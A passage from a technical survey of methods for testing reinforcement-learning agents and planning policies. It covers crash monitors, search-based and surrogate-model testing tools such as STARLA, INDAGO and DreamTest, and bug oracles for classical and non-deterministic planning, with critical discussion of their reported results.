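Crashes can also be used to train a monitor that warns of imminent failure. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the last 25 steps before a fall from 25 steps taken at random from a successful BipedalWalker episode. Accuracy was between 93% and 100%, even when the classifiers were trained on crashes found by one method and tested on crashes found by another. The false alarm rate was mostly below 1% and never above 5.2%. This suggests that falls found by different methods look similar shortly before they happen.

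This is an easier task than preventing falls. In BipedalWalker, 25 steps last half a second, and by then the robot may already be unable to recover. Crashes also made up 30% of the classifiers' data, compared with 1.6% of random episodes. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.24% of normal 25-step stretches, a typical rate in the experiment, would interrupt nearly 3% of successful 300-step episodes, because each contains 12 such stretches. With crashes in only 1.6% of episodes, most of its alarms would be false even if it caught every fall.

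## Searching for failures with learned predictors

If a program can predict the outcome from the configuration alone, a tester can screen thousands of configurations and run the agent only on those predicted to be most dangerous. A monitor that warns of a fall half a second ahead doesn't help with this choice, because the agent is already running by then. Uesato and colleagues screened 10,000 random poses at a time. Later tools also alter the configurations to make them more dangerous.

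### Testing as optimisation

Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. A fitness function scores each candidate configuration, and a search algorithm changes the configurations to raise the score. A hill climber starts from one configuration, makes several slightly different copies, keeps the highest-scoring version, and repeats this until time runs out. A genetic algorithm works on a population of configurations. It picks high-scoring pairs, swaps parts of them (crossover), adds small random changes (mutation) and drops the lowest-scoring members. In a parking task, crossover might combine the target slot from one configuration with the parked cars from another. A hill climber can get stuck on a configuration that no small change improves, and crossover can escape by making larger changes.

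The fitness score has to vary among passing tests. If the score is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the agent crashes in 1.4% of configurations, a random population of 50 contains no crash 49% of the time. In that case every candidate scores zero, and the algorithm can only choose at random which ones to keep. A graded score, such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road, avoids this problem. If a sharper bend makes the car drift by 80 centimetres instead of 50, the search has made progress even though the test still passes.

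A learned predictor can supply a graded score too, since its output is a number between 0 and 1. It also makes the search fast enough to be practical. A search may score 5,000 candidates to produce a single test, and running them all in CARLA would take 25 hours at 18 seconds per episode.

### Evolving whole episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, an early tool that evolves recorded episodes and not only their starting conditions. STARLA represents an episode as a sequence of states and actions. Its crossover step joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another, which makes sense only if both pass through nearly the same state.

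STARLA finds such states by comparing the agent's own estimates of future reward. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$. STARLA divides the estimate for each of the $n$ actions by a chosen width $d$ and rounds up, which gives the state a label:

$$g(s) = \big(\lceil Q(s,a_1)/d \rceil, \ldots, \lceil Q(s,a_n)/d \rceil\big).$$

States with the same label belong to the same group.

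With $d = 1$, a state whose two actions have estimates of 12.3 and 8.6 is in the same group as one with estimates of 12.9 and 8.1, because both pairs round up to 13 and 9.

The search favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, and an uncertain agent, meaning one that barely prefers its chosen action to the next best. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, predicts failure from a list of the groups of states that occur in the episode. In Cart Pole, the forest classified 63% of episodes correctly with 195,073 groups, 97% with 1,035, and 77% with four. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the list includes states from the end of the episode, so the forest can recognise a failure from states at the edge of the track, where the failure has already happened.

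Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on two tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent failed if the cart left the track, but a fallen pole didn't count as a failure. In Mountain Car, the agent failed if it went over the left edge.

| | Episodes | Failures, random testing | Failures, STARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 |
| Cart Pole, including STARLA's starting population | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 |
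| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 390 | 466 |
| Mountain Car, including STARLA's starting population | 4,448 | 591 | 657 |

STARLA needs 1,500 random episodes to start from, and its lead shrinks to 25% and 11% when those episodes count towards the budget. A third of the random Cart Pole episodes failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing might work better when simulations are fast.

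The comparison may also favour STARLA because some of the failures it finds depend on false observations, which random testing never supplied. When STARLA replays a spliced episode and the agent picks a different action from the recorded one, STARLA shows the agent the recorded state instead of the true one. If the agent then takes the recorded action, the run continues. Zolfagharian and colleagues compare these replacements to sensor noise, and report that 94% of them in Cart Pole were within a cosine distance of 0.25 of the true state. But two state vectors within that distance can be up to 41 degrees apart, and cosine distance ignores their lengths.

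They also trained decision trees to describe the failures. One rule for Cart Pole predicts failure if the episode includes a state with the cart close to the right edge and the pole leaning far to the right, but none with the pole nearly upright and some track left. An engineer can see from this rule that the agent got into trouble well before it left the track. The trees had a median precision of about 99%, but all the failing examples came from STARLA and all the passing ones from random runs, so a tree could score well partly by distinguishing spliced episodes from ordinary ones. In a later thesis, Zolfagharian (2024) paired STARLA with SMARLA, which monitors the agent for safety violations while it runs.

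### Dangerous moments on a known route

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) searched the task itself, the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, for dangerous moments before running any agent. Their program tries one action after another until Mario reaches the goal or loses a life. After a death, it backs up to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. The path that reaches the goal is the reference trace.

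A boundary state is a state on this path where the search had earlier taken a different action and had to back up. Mario can still survive there, but at least one action leads to a dead end. If outcomes depend on chance, the program has to repeat each action. To see an outcome of probability $p$ with confidence $c$ takes

$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions, or 22 for an outcome with probability 0.1 and a confidence of 90%.

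To test an agent, the program replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then lets the agent play for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario loses a life. The rest of the reference trace shows that Mario could have survived, so if chance plays little part, testers can attribute the failure to the agent without running a second policy.

An agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed about 10% of these tests, while one with a larger set of moves failed about 38%. The agents had the least trouble at the earliest boundary states, which they had encountered most often in training. Starting the agent slightly before or after a boundary state exposed failures that did not occur when it started exactly there. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster.

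Tappler and colleagues also checked whether reward predicted safety. Agents with higher rewards generally failed less often, with a correlation of −0.7, but among the agents with little training, the safest one had the lowest reward.

The agent might never get into some of these situations by itself, so the 38% does not measure how often it fails in ordinary play. The method finds only the dangers along one route, and it needs a task that a program can solve by trial and error. AIProbe's planner failed to solve BipedalWalker this way.

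### Predicting failure from the configuration

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduces INDAGO, which searches for new configurations rather than for dangerous moments within one. INDAGO trains a small neural network, the surrogate model, on the agent's training log, which records each episode's configuration and whether the agent failed. The search uses the surrogate's predicted probability of failure as its fitness function.

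The search can start from random configurations or from failures in the log. Since the surrogate is a neural network, INDAGO can calculate how quickly the predicted risk changes with each number in the configuration. It then alters the number with the greatest effect. For example, if turning the car further from its slot raises the predicted risk most, INDAGO changes the car's heading and leaves the parked cars where they are. After 5 to 30 seconds of search, it runs the agent on the configuration with the highest predicted risk.

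Biagiola and Tonella tested three agents. The first had to park a car, and 24 numbers set the target slot, the occupied slots, and the car's position and heading. The second controlled a walking humanoid, whose starting state consisted of 47 numbers that each varied by at most 0.03. The third drove a simulated car along a track made of 12 segments. The table shows the average number of failures per 100 tests.

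| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random pool (Uesato and colleagues' method) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaying failures from training | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| INDAGO with hill climber | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO with genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Predicted risk was clearly useful, but hill climbing on it was not always better than choosing from a random pool. In Parking, hill climbing found no more failures. Biagiola and Tonella point out that random parking layouts are quick to generate and few are invalid, so a pool covers them well. Random tracks often cross themselves or break some other rule, so modifying a valid track is faster than generating a new valid one.

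The count also doesn't show how varied the failures were. The genetic algorithm's 42 tracks mostly made the car fail in the same way. On a scale where 100% means that failures are evenly spread across the kinds of behaviour, they scored 13%, compared with 87% for the hill climber's 11 tracks. Biagiola and Tonella therefore recommend the hill climber. When they resumed training on all the failing configurations, the agents learned to succeed in every one, so the failures were avoidable.

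The surrogates were poor classifiers. The one for Driving detected only 12% of the failures in its test data, and three quarters of the cases it flagged as failures were not failures. A search can still work with such a surrogate as long as the score tends to rise as failure becomes more likely.

In a second experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents on easier versions of the tasks, which left only 17 recorded failures in Parking and 13 in Driving. They then compared the pass/fail surrogate with a graded one that predicted how close an episode came to failure, measured by the robot's height in Humanoid and the car's distance from the centre of the track in Driving. With the graded surrogate, failures per 100 tests rose from 3 to 12 in Humanoid and from 3 to 10 in Driving. They stayed at 3 in Parking, where the graded signal was the length of the episode, which can be long merely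 because the car started far from its slot.

INDAGO-Nexus, the successor to INDAGO, looks for tests that are varied as well as risky (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025, *The Pursuit of Diversity*). It gives each candidate a second score for its distance from the tests already chosen. Usually no candidate is best on both scores, so the program picks a compromise. In Parking, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 10 failures to INDAGO's 14.5, but they fell into 7 behavioural clusters rather than 5. In Driving, the number of clusters rose from 3 to 5.5, though it varied widely between runs. In Humanoid, both tools typically found only one or two failures, all of one kind.

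### Simulating the episode in a learned model

These surrogates learn only from the beginning and end of each training episode, whereas *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the steps in between. It trains a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops from one step to the next. The training data for each episode are the configuration, the observations, actions and rewards at each step, a flag that marks the end, and the outcome. The model also learns to imitate the agent's actions, so it can later simulate an episode without running the agent or the simulator.

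To score a new configuration $c$, DreamTest works as follows:

1. Convert the configuration into an initial internal state, part of which is random.
2. Predict the agent's next action and use it to update the internal state, again with some randomness.
3. Predict $\hat d_t$, the probability that the episode ends at this step, and $\hat y_t$, the probability that such an ending would be a failure.
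4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a fixed limit.

One pass through these steps is a rollout. The probability that rollout $k$ is still running after step $t$ is $S_{k,t} = \prod_{i \le t}(1-\hat d_{k,i})$, so it ends exactly at step $t$ with probability $S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}$. Any probability left over when the rollout stops goes to its last step. The score averages over $K$ rollouts:

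$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}.$$

For example, suppose a rollout has three steps and ends at the first, second or third with probability 0.1, 0.45 or 0.45. If the failure predictions at those steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the rollout scores $0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425$. If a second rollout scores 0.125, the configuration's score is the average of the two, 0.275.

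Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five other surrogates on the same three kinds of task. They paired each surrogate in turn with a genetic algorithm, a hill climber where possible, and ranking, which picks the highest-scoring of 3,000 random configurations. Each combination produced 50 tests. The table shows the average number of failures that were not already in the training log.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar (driving) |
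|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with its best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Strongest other surrogate with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Difference | +29% | +22% | +79% |

Random testing and MDPFuzz found fewer than one new failure in Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four in Humanoid. The 22% lead in Humanoid could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$).

Each surrogate in the table is an ensemble that averages the scores of ten separately trained models. A single DreamTest model found 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7 failures. In Parking and Humanoid, this was fewer than the best competing ensemble found, so averaging ten models mattered about as much as the choice of surrogate.

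Xu and colleagues removed or weakened parts of DreamTest one at a time to see which were responsible for its performance. They measured how well each version ranked failures above passes, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area equal to the failure rate.

| Version | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
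| One rollout per configuration | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Rollouts cut to half length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Only the last step's failure prediction | 0.062 | 0.178 | 0.150 |
| No rollout | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Strongest other surrogate | 0.074 | 0.178 | 0.263 |

The version of DreamTest without rollouts uses the same trained network but predicts failure directly from the network's representation of the configuration. In DonkeyCar, it did worse than the best other surrogate, so the rollouts account for all of DreamTest's lead there. In Parking, it kept more than half of the lead, which suggests that learning from individual steps helps even without simulating an episode. In Humanoid, rollouts made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

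The results for shorter rollouts are harder to interpret. In Humanoid, DreamTest performed much worse with half a rollout than with none, possibly because it learns to predict failure only from the final states of episodes. A shortened rollout stops mid-episode, in a state the failure predictor wasn't trained on.

The simulated episodes can be useful even when they are inaccurate. In DonkeyCar, they separated dangerous tracks from safe ones, although their average error after 30 steps was 0.55 standard deviations, hardly better than the 0.60 from always predicting the average training episode. Xu and colleagues plan to have DreamTest call the real policy instead of an imitation of it. This might improve accuracy, because the imitation learns from a log that also contains the actions of weaker, earlier versions of the agent.

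Xu and colleagues counted failures per simulator run, which leaves out the time spent choosing tests. In Parking, DreamTest with hill climbing found 29 times as many new failures per test as random testing, but 50 tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If an episode lasted less than about 1.2 seconds, random testing would find more new failures per hour than DreamTest, even without counting the time to train ten world models.

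### Stale labels and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues also identified two errors in earlier evaluations. One is to assume that a configuration that defeated the agent during training will still defeat the finished agent. They ran the finished Parking agent on 4,547 configurations from the log. It passed 71 of the configurations recorded as failures, about three in five, and failed 20 recorded as passes. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

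Biagiola and Tonella had already tried to limit this problem by discarding the earliest episodes, and Zolfagharian and colleagues by sampling later episodes more often. Neither precaution removes it, partly because agents take random actions during training to explore, so a failure in the log may have nothing to do with the configuration. The failures in INDAGO's results were all confirmed on the finished agent, so stale labels don't affect those counts, but they do affect the measured accuracy of the surrogates.

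Far more labels changed in the other two tasks, 7.9% in Humanoid and 10.0% in DonkeyCar, but about as many failures became passes as passes became failures (439 and 406 in Humanoid). Many of these changes are probably due to chance. Biagiola and Tonella found that both simulators are non-deterministic, so the same configuration can pass in one run and fail in another, and Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. DreamTest still ranked failures best on average with the new labels.

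The other error is to count failures that were already in the log as ones the search found. A search that starts from recorded failures can return one of them unchanged. In DonkeyCar, DreamTest with the genetic algorithm proposed 50 tests, of which an average of 36.8 failed. But 33.0 of these were exact copies from the log, and the 3.8 new failures covered barely more than one kind of behaviour. Simple ranking produced far fewer failures in total but found 12.2 new ones, covering about five kinds of behaviour.

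An unknown number of the 42 driving failures that INDAGO found with a genetic algorithm may also be copies, because its search started from recorded failures too. Xu and colleagues' own rule is also lenient, since it counts a configuration as new if any number in it differs at the fourth decimal place. They therefore also clustered the new failures by behaviour, varying the number of clusters from 2 to 40. DreamTest with ranking covered the most clusters at almost every setting in Parking and Humanoid, but in DonkeyCar it did so only when the clusters were small.

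### What a surrogate cannot find

Like Uesato and colleagues' predictor, these surrogates learn only from what happened during training. The log contains few examples of failures that first appeared late in training, and none of situations that never arose. Xu and colleagues tested the surrogates on parking slots absent from their training data. On these slots, DreamTest scored a random failure above a random pass only 63% of the time, compared with 81% for unusual starting positions and 50% for guessing.

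The rules for valid configurations also prevent the search from finding some failures. For example, INDAGO's tracks had to include at least three curves, one of them turning by 120 degrees or more, to avoid trivial tests, so the search could not find failures that occur only on gentler roads.

DreamTest needs a log of every step from the agent's training. A tester outside the company that trained the agent may not have this log, and developers who didn't save one would have to train the agent again.

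The scores don't measure how often the agent fails either. DreamTest's training data contains a higher proportion of failures than the log, so its scores can rank configurations but are not probabilities of failure.

A stronger search algorithm doesn't solve these problems, because it finds configurations with higher predicted risk and so is even less likely to find failures that the surrogate rates as safe. A tester can find those only by running some tests on configurations with low predicted risk.

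## Testing learned policies on planning problems

In a planning problem, the tester has the written rules of the world and can often use them to prove that an agent could have done better, whereas a surrogate model can only predict that the agent will fail. Researchers at Saarland University and their collaborators have developed many of the methods for finding such proofs since 2022.

### A planning task and a policy for it

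A classical planning task has five parts:

- variables, each with a finite list of possible values (a state gives every variable a value);
- actions, each with preconditions, which are values that must hold before the agent can act, and effects, which are the values that the action sets;
- a cost for each action;
- an initial state;
- a goal, which fixes the values of some of the variables.

Each action has exactly one outcome. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

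In Blocksworld, a standard example, the agent rearranges stacks of blocks. Suppose that block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. For each block, one variable records what it stands on and another records whether its top is clear. The action "move A from the table onto B" has three preconditions: A is on the table, A's top is clear, and B's top is clear. Its effects are that A is on B and B's top is no longer clear. The shortest plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. A policy that puts A onto B before B is on C has to take A off again and needs at least five moves in total.

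Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements and ten have 58,941,091. An optimal planner has to rule out every better plan, which soon takes too long as blocks are added. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) used tasks of up to about 50 blocks to test Action Schema Networks (ASNets), a type of neural network that learns one policy for a whole domain, meaning all tasks with the same kinds of action. An ASNet trains on small tasks, for which a planner can quickly supply good actions, and then runs on larger ones. Each call to the network typically took at least 0.2 seconds, so a run of 300 actions took at least a minute, and running the policy took up a large part of the testing time.

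Steinmetz and colleagues looked for two kinds of bug. In a goal-reaching bug, the policy never reaches the goal from a state where a plan to reach it exists. In a cost bug, the policy reaches the goal but a plan with lower cost exists, as with the five-move policy above.

They considered blaming single actions instead of states, but this can miss a failure. In a corridor with an exit at each end, an agent in the left half can walk right to get out, and an agent in the right half can walk left. If the length of the route doesn't matter, each choice belongs to some policy that succeeds. But an agent whose policy makes both choices walks back and forth forever.

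### Why a lower bound cannot confirm a bug

Let $h^*(s)$ be the cost of the lowest-cost plan from state $s$, and $c^\pi(s)$ the cost of the policy's plan, which is infinite if the policy never reaches the goal. The state is a bug if $c^\pi(s) > h^*(s)$. Planning researchers have many ways to compute a lower bound $h(s)$ on $h^*(s)$ without finding the lowest-cost plan. Such a bound can't confirm a bug, because $c^\pi(s)$ can exceed $h(s)$ and still equal $h^*(s)$.

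An optimistic bound can rule out a bug but can't confirm one. If the policy's plan costs 5 and the bound is also 5, the policy is optimal from this state. If the bound is 2, the cheapest plan may cost anything from 2 to 5. Confirming a bug requires a pessimistic bound $H(s) \ge h^*(s)$ that is lower than the policy's cost, because a better plan must then exist.

Comparing two states looks more promising. Between states $s_0$ and $s$, the cheapest cost can rise by at most $H(s) - h(s_0)$. If the policy's cost rises by more than that, the policy must be doing worse than necessary at $s$, and the optimistic bound $h(s_0)$ seems to have helped. But in that case

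$$c^\pi(s) > H(s) + \left(c^\pi(s_0) - h(s_0)\right) \ge H(s),$$

because $h(s_0)$ can't exceed the policy's cost at $s_0$. The pessimistic bound at $s$ would have been enough by itself. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that this is true of every way to confirm a bug by comparing such bounds at two states.

### Finding a better plan

They used several oracles to show that a better plan exists:

- Aras, an existing tool, takes the policy's plan and tries to improve it, by removing unnecessary actions and searching among similar plans.
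- The lookahead oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions and then runs the policy from where each one ends. If any of these runs does better than the original, the state is a bug.
- The undo oracle applies where the agent can always repair the effects of its actions. Every test state then has a plan, so any failure to reach the goal is a bug.
- The inverse oracle applies where each action has an exact opposite. If a test state lies three moves from a state with a ten-move plan, walking back and following that plan takes 13 moves. A policy that needs 20 has a bug.

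The test states come from random walks. The generator keeps a pool that at first contains only the task's initial state. It picks a state from the pool, takes between one and five random actions, adds the final state to the pool, and repeats until it has 200 states or five hours have passed. It skips actions that lead to a provable dead end. An optimistic bound can identify these dead ends, because an infinite bound proves that no plan exists.

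A quality bias steers the walks towards states from which the policy needs many steps to reach the goal. If three actions lead to states from which the policy needs 4, 6 and 10 steps, the generator picks them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If the policy fails from one of these states, the state goes into the pool immediately. A novelty filter admits a state only if it contains a value, or pair of values, that no state in the pool has.

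Steinmetz and colleagues included only tasks that the policy solved from the initial state. The table shows how many test states were confirmed bugs, with the novelty filter on. Percentages for goal-reaching bugs are out of all test states, while those for cost bugs are out of the test states from which the policy reached the goal.

| Domain | Goal-reaching bugs, no bias | Goal-reaching bugs, with bias | Cost bugs, no bias | Cost bugs, with bias |
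|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.5% | 64.4% | 33.8% | 56.5% |
| Satellite: schedule observations | 16.9% | 85.7% | 38.3% | 74.9% |
| Transport: deliver packages by truck | 17.7% | 50.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| VisitAll: visit the cells of a grid | 79.9% | 86.9% | 28.8% | 23.1% |
| Gripper: carry balls between rooms | 0% | 0% | 87.1% | 90.2% |

To weigh the possible actions, the biased generator runs the policy from each resulting state and keeps every failure it finds. Some of the rise from 8.5% to 64.4% in Blocksworld therefore comes from testing several neighbouring states for each one that enters the pool. These extra runs take time. In the tasks that Steinmetz and colleagues followed for 48 hours, the biased generator was slower to find its first bugs but usually found more in the end.

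In Gripper, the policy reached the goal from every test state, so testing only for success would have found nothing wrong, but Aras improved 90.1% of its plans. The lookahead oracle improved only 15.2% of them, though it did better than Aras in Blocksworld (49.0% to 20.1%). The inverse oracle never confirmed more than 5%, since returning to an earlier state and restarting there rarely helps.

The novelty filter barely changed the share of bugs, but it spread them out. In Transport, goal-reaching bugs formed an average of 1.1 connected regions per task without the filter and 5.7 with it.

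### Deriving "easier" from the rules

Eniser and colleagues' metamorphic tests, which compare an agent's results on a harder and an easier state, rely on a person to decide which state is easier. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, a program works this out from the rules of the task. It computes a dominance function $D(s,t)$, which satisfies

$$D(s,t) \le h^*(s) - h^*(t).$$

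If $D(s,t) = 2$, an optimal plan from $t$ costs at least 2 less than an optimal plan from $s$. For example, $s$ and $t$ could be states of a delivery task that differ only in one package, which is at the depot in $s$ and delivered in $t$. Any plan from $s$ has to load and unload that package, so an optimal plan from $t$ needs at least two fewer actions. The program divides the variables into small groups, compares the states within each group and adds up the results.

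It also stores an upper bound on the lowest plan cost from every state it encounters, and each new bound can tighten others. *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* (Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. If $s$ has a plan of cost 5 and $D(s,t) = 2$, then $t$ has a plan of cost 3 or less, so a policy that incurs a cost of 4 from $t$ has a bug. Negative values can also help. If $D(s,t) = -2$, the bound for $t$ is 7, so a policy that incurs a cost of 8 from $t$ or never reaches the goal has a bug.

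In Satellite, comparisons between states identified 52.7% of the test states as bugs on their own. A search-based oracle that used Aras where the policy had a plan, and a fast planner where it had none, identified 54.5%. Combining the two approaches with a short search raised the figure to 58.1%. In three domains, comparisons with an added lookahead search also found bugs so early that the best search-based oracle took over half an hour to catch up.

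The same experiments cast some doubt on the assumption that optimal planning is impractical. An ordinary optimal planner given up to 30 minutes per state identified 34.4% of the Transport states as bugs, compared with 35.4% for the combined oracle, and the two tied in Storage, a warehouse domain. But these figures cover only states that every oracle in the comparison processed within four hours, which favours slow oracles.

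### The shape of a policy's run

A long run may only mean that the goal is far away. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, therefore examined the path that the policy takes. Each of their three biases considers every pair of states $s_i$ and $s_j$ on the run, with $s_i$ first. It takes the cost of the policy's path between them, subtracts an estimate, and keeps the largest result:

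- The detour bias subtracts the estimated cheapest cost from $s_i$ to $s_j$.
- The loopiness bias subtracts the estimated cost of going back from $s_j$ to $s_i$, so it is high when the policy has done a lot of work and almost returned to where it was.
- The surface bias subtracts the estimated progress towards the goal.

If a policy spends 12 actions between two states that the estimate puts 4 apart, the detour score is 8.

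In Beluga, a domain based on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus, the detour bias raised the share of confirmed bugs to 51.8%, from 41.7% with the older quality bias. In Blocksworld, the choice of bias made almost no difference. Eisenhut and colleagues report that at least one new bias beat both older methods, the quality bias and unbiased walks, in 12 of 18 combinations of domain and policy type. This count is weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the five methods were new, so a new one would be expected to come out best in about 11 of the 18 combinations even if all five were equally good. The large gains in a few domains are more convincing.

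They doubt that further work on biases will achieve much, because even ideal biases, which use exact distances instead of estimates, were generally not much better than the practical ones. With exact distances, a positive detour score would prove that a solvable state is a bug.

### Using bugs in training

In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a policy for bugs during reinforcement learning and used the bugs they found to train it further. Their program first generates pairs of states in which one state is easier than the other. At 50 points during training, it runs the current policy several times from both states in each pair. If the policy gets less reward from the easier state every time, the easier state counts as a bug, and later training episodes may start from it.

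The program chooses a bug with probability $\alpha(1-\Delta)$ and an ordinary start otherwise. Here $\Delta$ is the average change in reward between consecutive recent episodes, after dividing all rewards by the largest. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.5 in five of the six tasks. The agent therefore gets less practice on bugs when rewards fluctuate sharply.

Policies trained this way had clearly fewer bugs than ordinary ones with similar rewards in Lunar Lander and a highway-driving task, and slightly fewer in two grid games. The results were mixed for BipedalWalker and for driving through an intersection. The program draws its starting states for training from the same pool it uses to count bugs, so a lower count may partly reflect training on the test states. Guided training also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often.

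Test results can also help developers choose among versions of a policy saved during training. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) saved 240 versions of an ASNet and scored each on separate validation tasks by the number of tasks solved, the share of nearby states solved, and the share of those states with a confirmed bug. In Childsnack, a sandwich-making domain, the version with the best score solved an average of 35.8 of 60 new tasks. The original rule, which stops training once a policy has solved all its training tasks 20 times in a row, produced a version that solved 14.5.

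Almost all of this gain came from the validation tasks themselves, because choosing a version by how many of them it solved also gave 35.8. Testing for bugs mainly improved the quality of the plans. In Transport, 21.4% of test states were bugs in the version selected by bug testing, compared with 30.3% in the version selected by counting solved tasks. Eisenhut and colleagues also used the scores to decide which version to train further. This sometimes helped when they limited training to 40 rounds, but almost never when they allowed 240.

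### Earlier versions as oracles

The saved versions can also be used to find bugs. If an earlier version of the policy does better from some state than the final one, that state is a bug. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) keep 20 earlier versions and run up to five of them on a state, starting with those that have exposed the most bugs per attempt.

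A version can help even if it never reaches the goal. Suppose the final policy's run has a cost of 10 from $s$ to some later state $t$, and another 20 from $t$ to the goal. An earlier version gets from $s$ to $t$ at a cost of 6, then loops without reaching the goal. Following the earlier version to $t$ and the final policy from there gives a plan of cost 26, compared with 30 for the final policy alone. The program finds such combinations without building each one, because it stores the lowest known cost from each state to the goal and passes improvements back along every recorded run.

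It also checks the final policy's run backward from the end. If a state on the run is a bug, every earlier state is also a bug, because the agent could follow the same actions up to the later state and then switch to the better plan.

The table compares the combined oracle from 2023 with the earlier versions and with a combination of both. The first three columns of figures cover states from which the final policy failed, and the last three cover states from which it reached the goal.

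| Domain | Failed: 2023 oracle | Failed: earlier versions | Failed: both | Solved: 2023 oracle | Solved: earlier versions | Solved: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 48.1% | 35.4% | 75.0% | 33.4% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| Floortile | 2.6% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 31.6% | 23.3% | 32.4% |
| Sokoban | 73.2% | 6.1% | 73.2% | 28.5% | 5.3% | 28.5% |
| Transport | 98.6% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 36.9% | 47.1% | 56.3% |

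In Blocksworld, the combination confirmed far more failures as bugs than either approach alone. Every Blocksworld arrangement is solvable, so every failure there is a bug, but the combination still missed a quarter of them. The undo oracle would have confirmed them all without a search. In Floortile and Sokoban, the agent can get permanently stuck, so the table doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were avoidable.

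Earlier versions help most where they differ from the final policy. In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles, the final policy solved 22 of 60 tasks, while it and nine earlier versions together solved 33. In Sokoban, where the agent pushes boxes around a warehouse, the total rose only from 7 to 8, and the earlier versions exposed few bugs. A developer who has saved earlier versions can use them without extra training, but an outside tester who receives only the finished policy has no earlier versions to compare it with.

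### Safety when outcomes are uncertain

In all these tasks, each action has a single known outcome. In a non-deterministic planning task, an action $a$ in state $s$ has a set of possible outcomes, $T(s,a)$, without probabilities. For example, a truck that brakes may or may not slow down. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to such tasks and tested for safety instead of cost.

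A policy is safe from a state if no possible series of outcomes leads to failure. They write this as a value that is 1 in a failed state, 0 at the goal, and otherwise

$$V^\pi(s) = \max_{s' \in T(s,\pi(s))} V^\pi(s').$$

Because of the maximum, one dangerous outcome is enough to make the policy unsafe. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it, and a safe state is a bug if the tested policy is unsafe from it.

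Worst-case analysis treats a one-in-a-billion outcome like a common one. If braking can fail at every step, then in the worst case it always fails, so no moving truck is safe, however long the road. To get a useful answer, the tester has to add a limit to the model, such as at most two failures in a row.

Jain and colleagues search for unsafe runs by letting the policy choose the actions while a fuzzer chooses their outcomes. The fuzzer looks ahead along the policy's possible runs and picks the outcomes that seem to lead closest to failure. If a truck fails by going past position 50, a truck at position 42 is 8 away. The fuzzer adds the distances when failure requires several conditions at once, and takes the smallest when any one condition is enough. This method found many more unsafe runs than random outcomes did in most of the non-deterministic tasks. Unlimited lookahead found the most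 unsafe runs and took the longest. In two versions of Blocksworld, no method found an unsafe run.

### Locating the fault

An unsafe run can contain many bugs, and Steinmetz and colleagues had left open how to find the decision responsible. For safety, Jain and colleagues define a fault as a decision that the policy makes in a safe state and that has at least one unsafe outcome. In the earlier example of a car accelerating towards a wall, the car could still have stopped during the first half second. All the states up to then are bugs, but the only fault is the decision after which the car can no longer stop.

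A run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must contain at least one fault, because at some step it crosses from safe to unsafe. It can contain several, because an agent in an unsafe state can't guarantee that it will avoid failure but may still return to safety by luck and then make another faulty decision.

Under this definition, the fault is the last decision that mattered, which isn't always the most informative one for repairing the policy. The car's earlier decisions to accelerate were just as bad, but they don't count as faults because the car could still have recovered from them.

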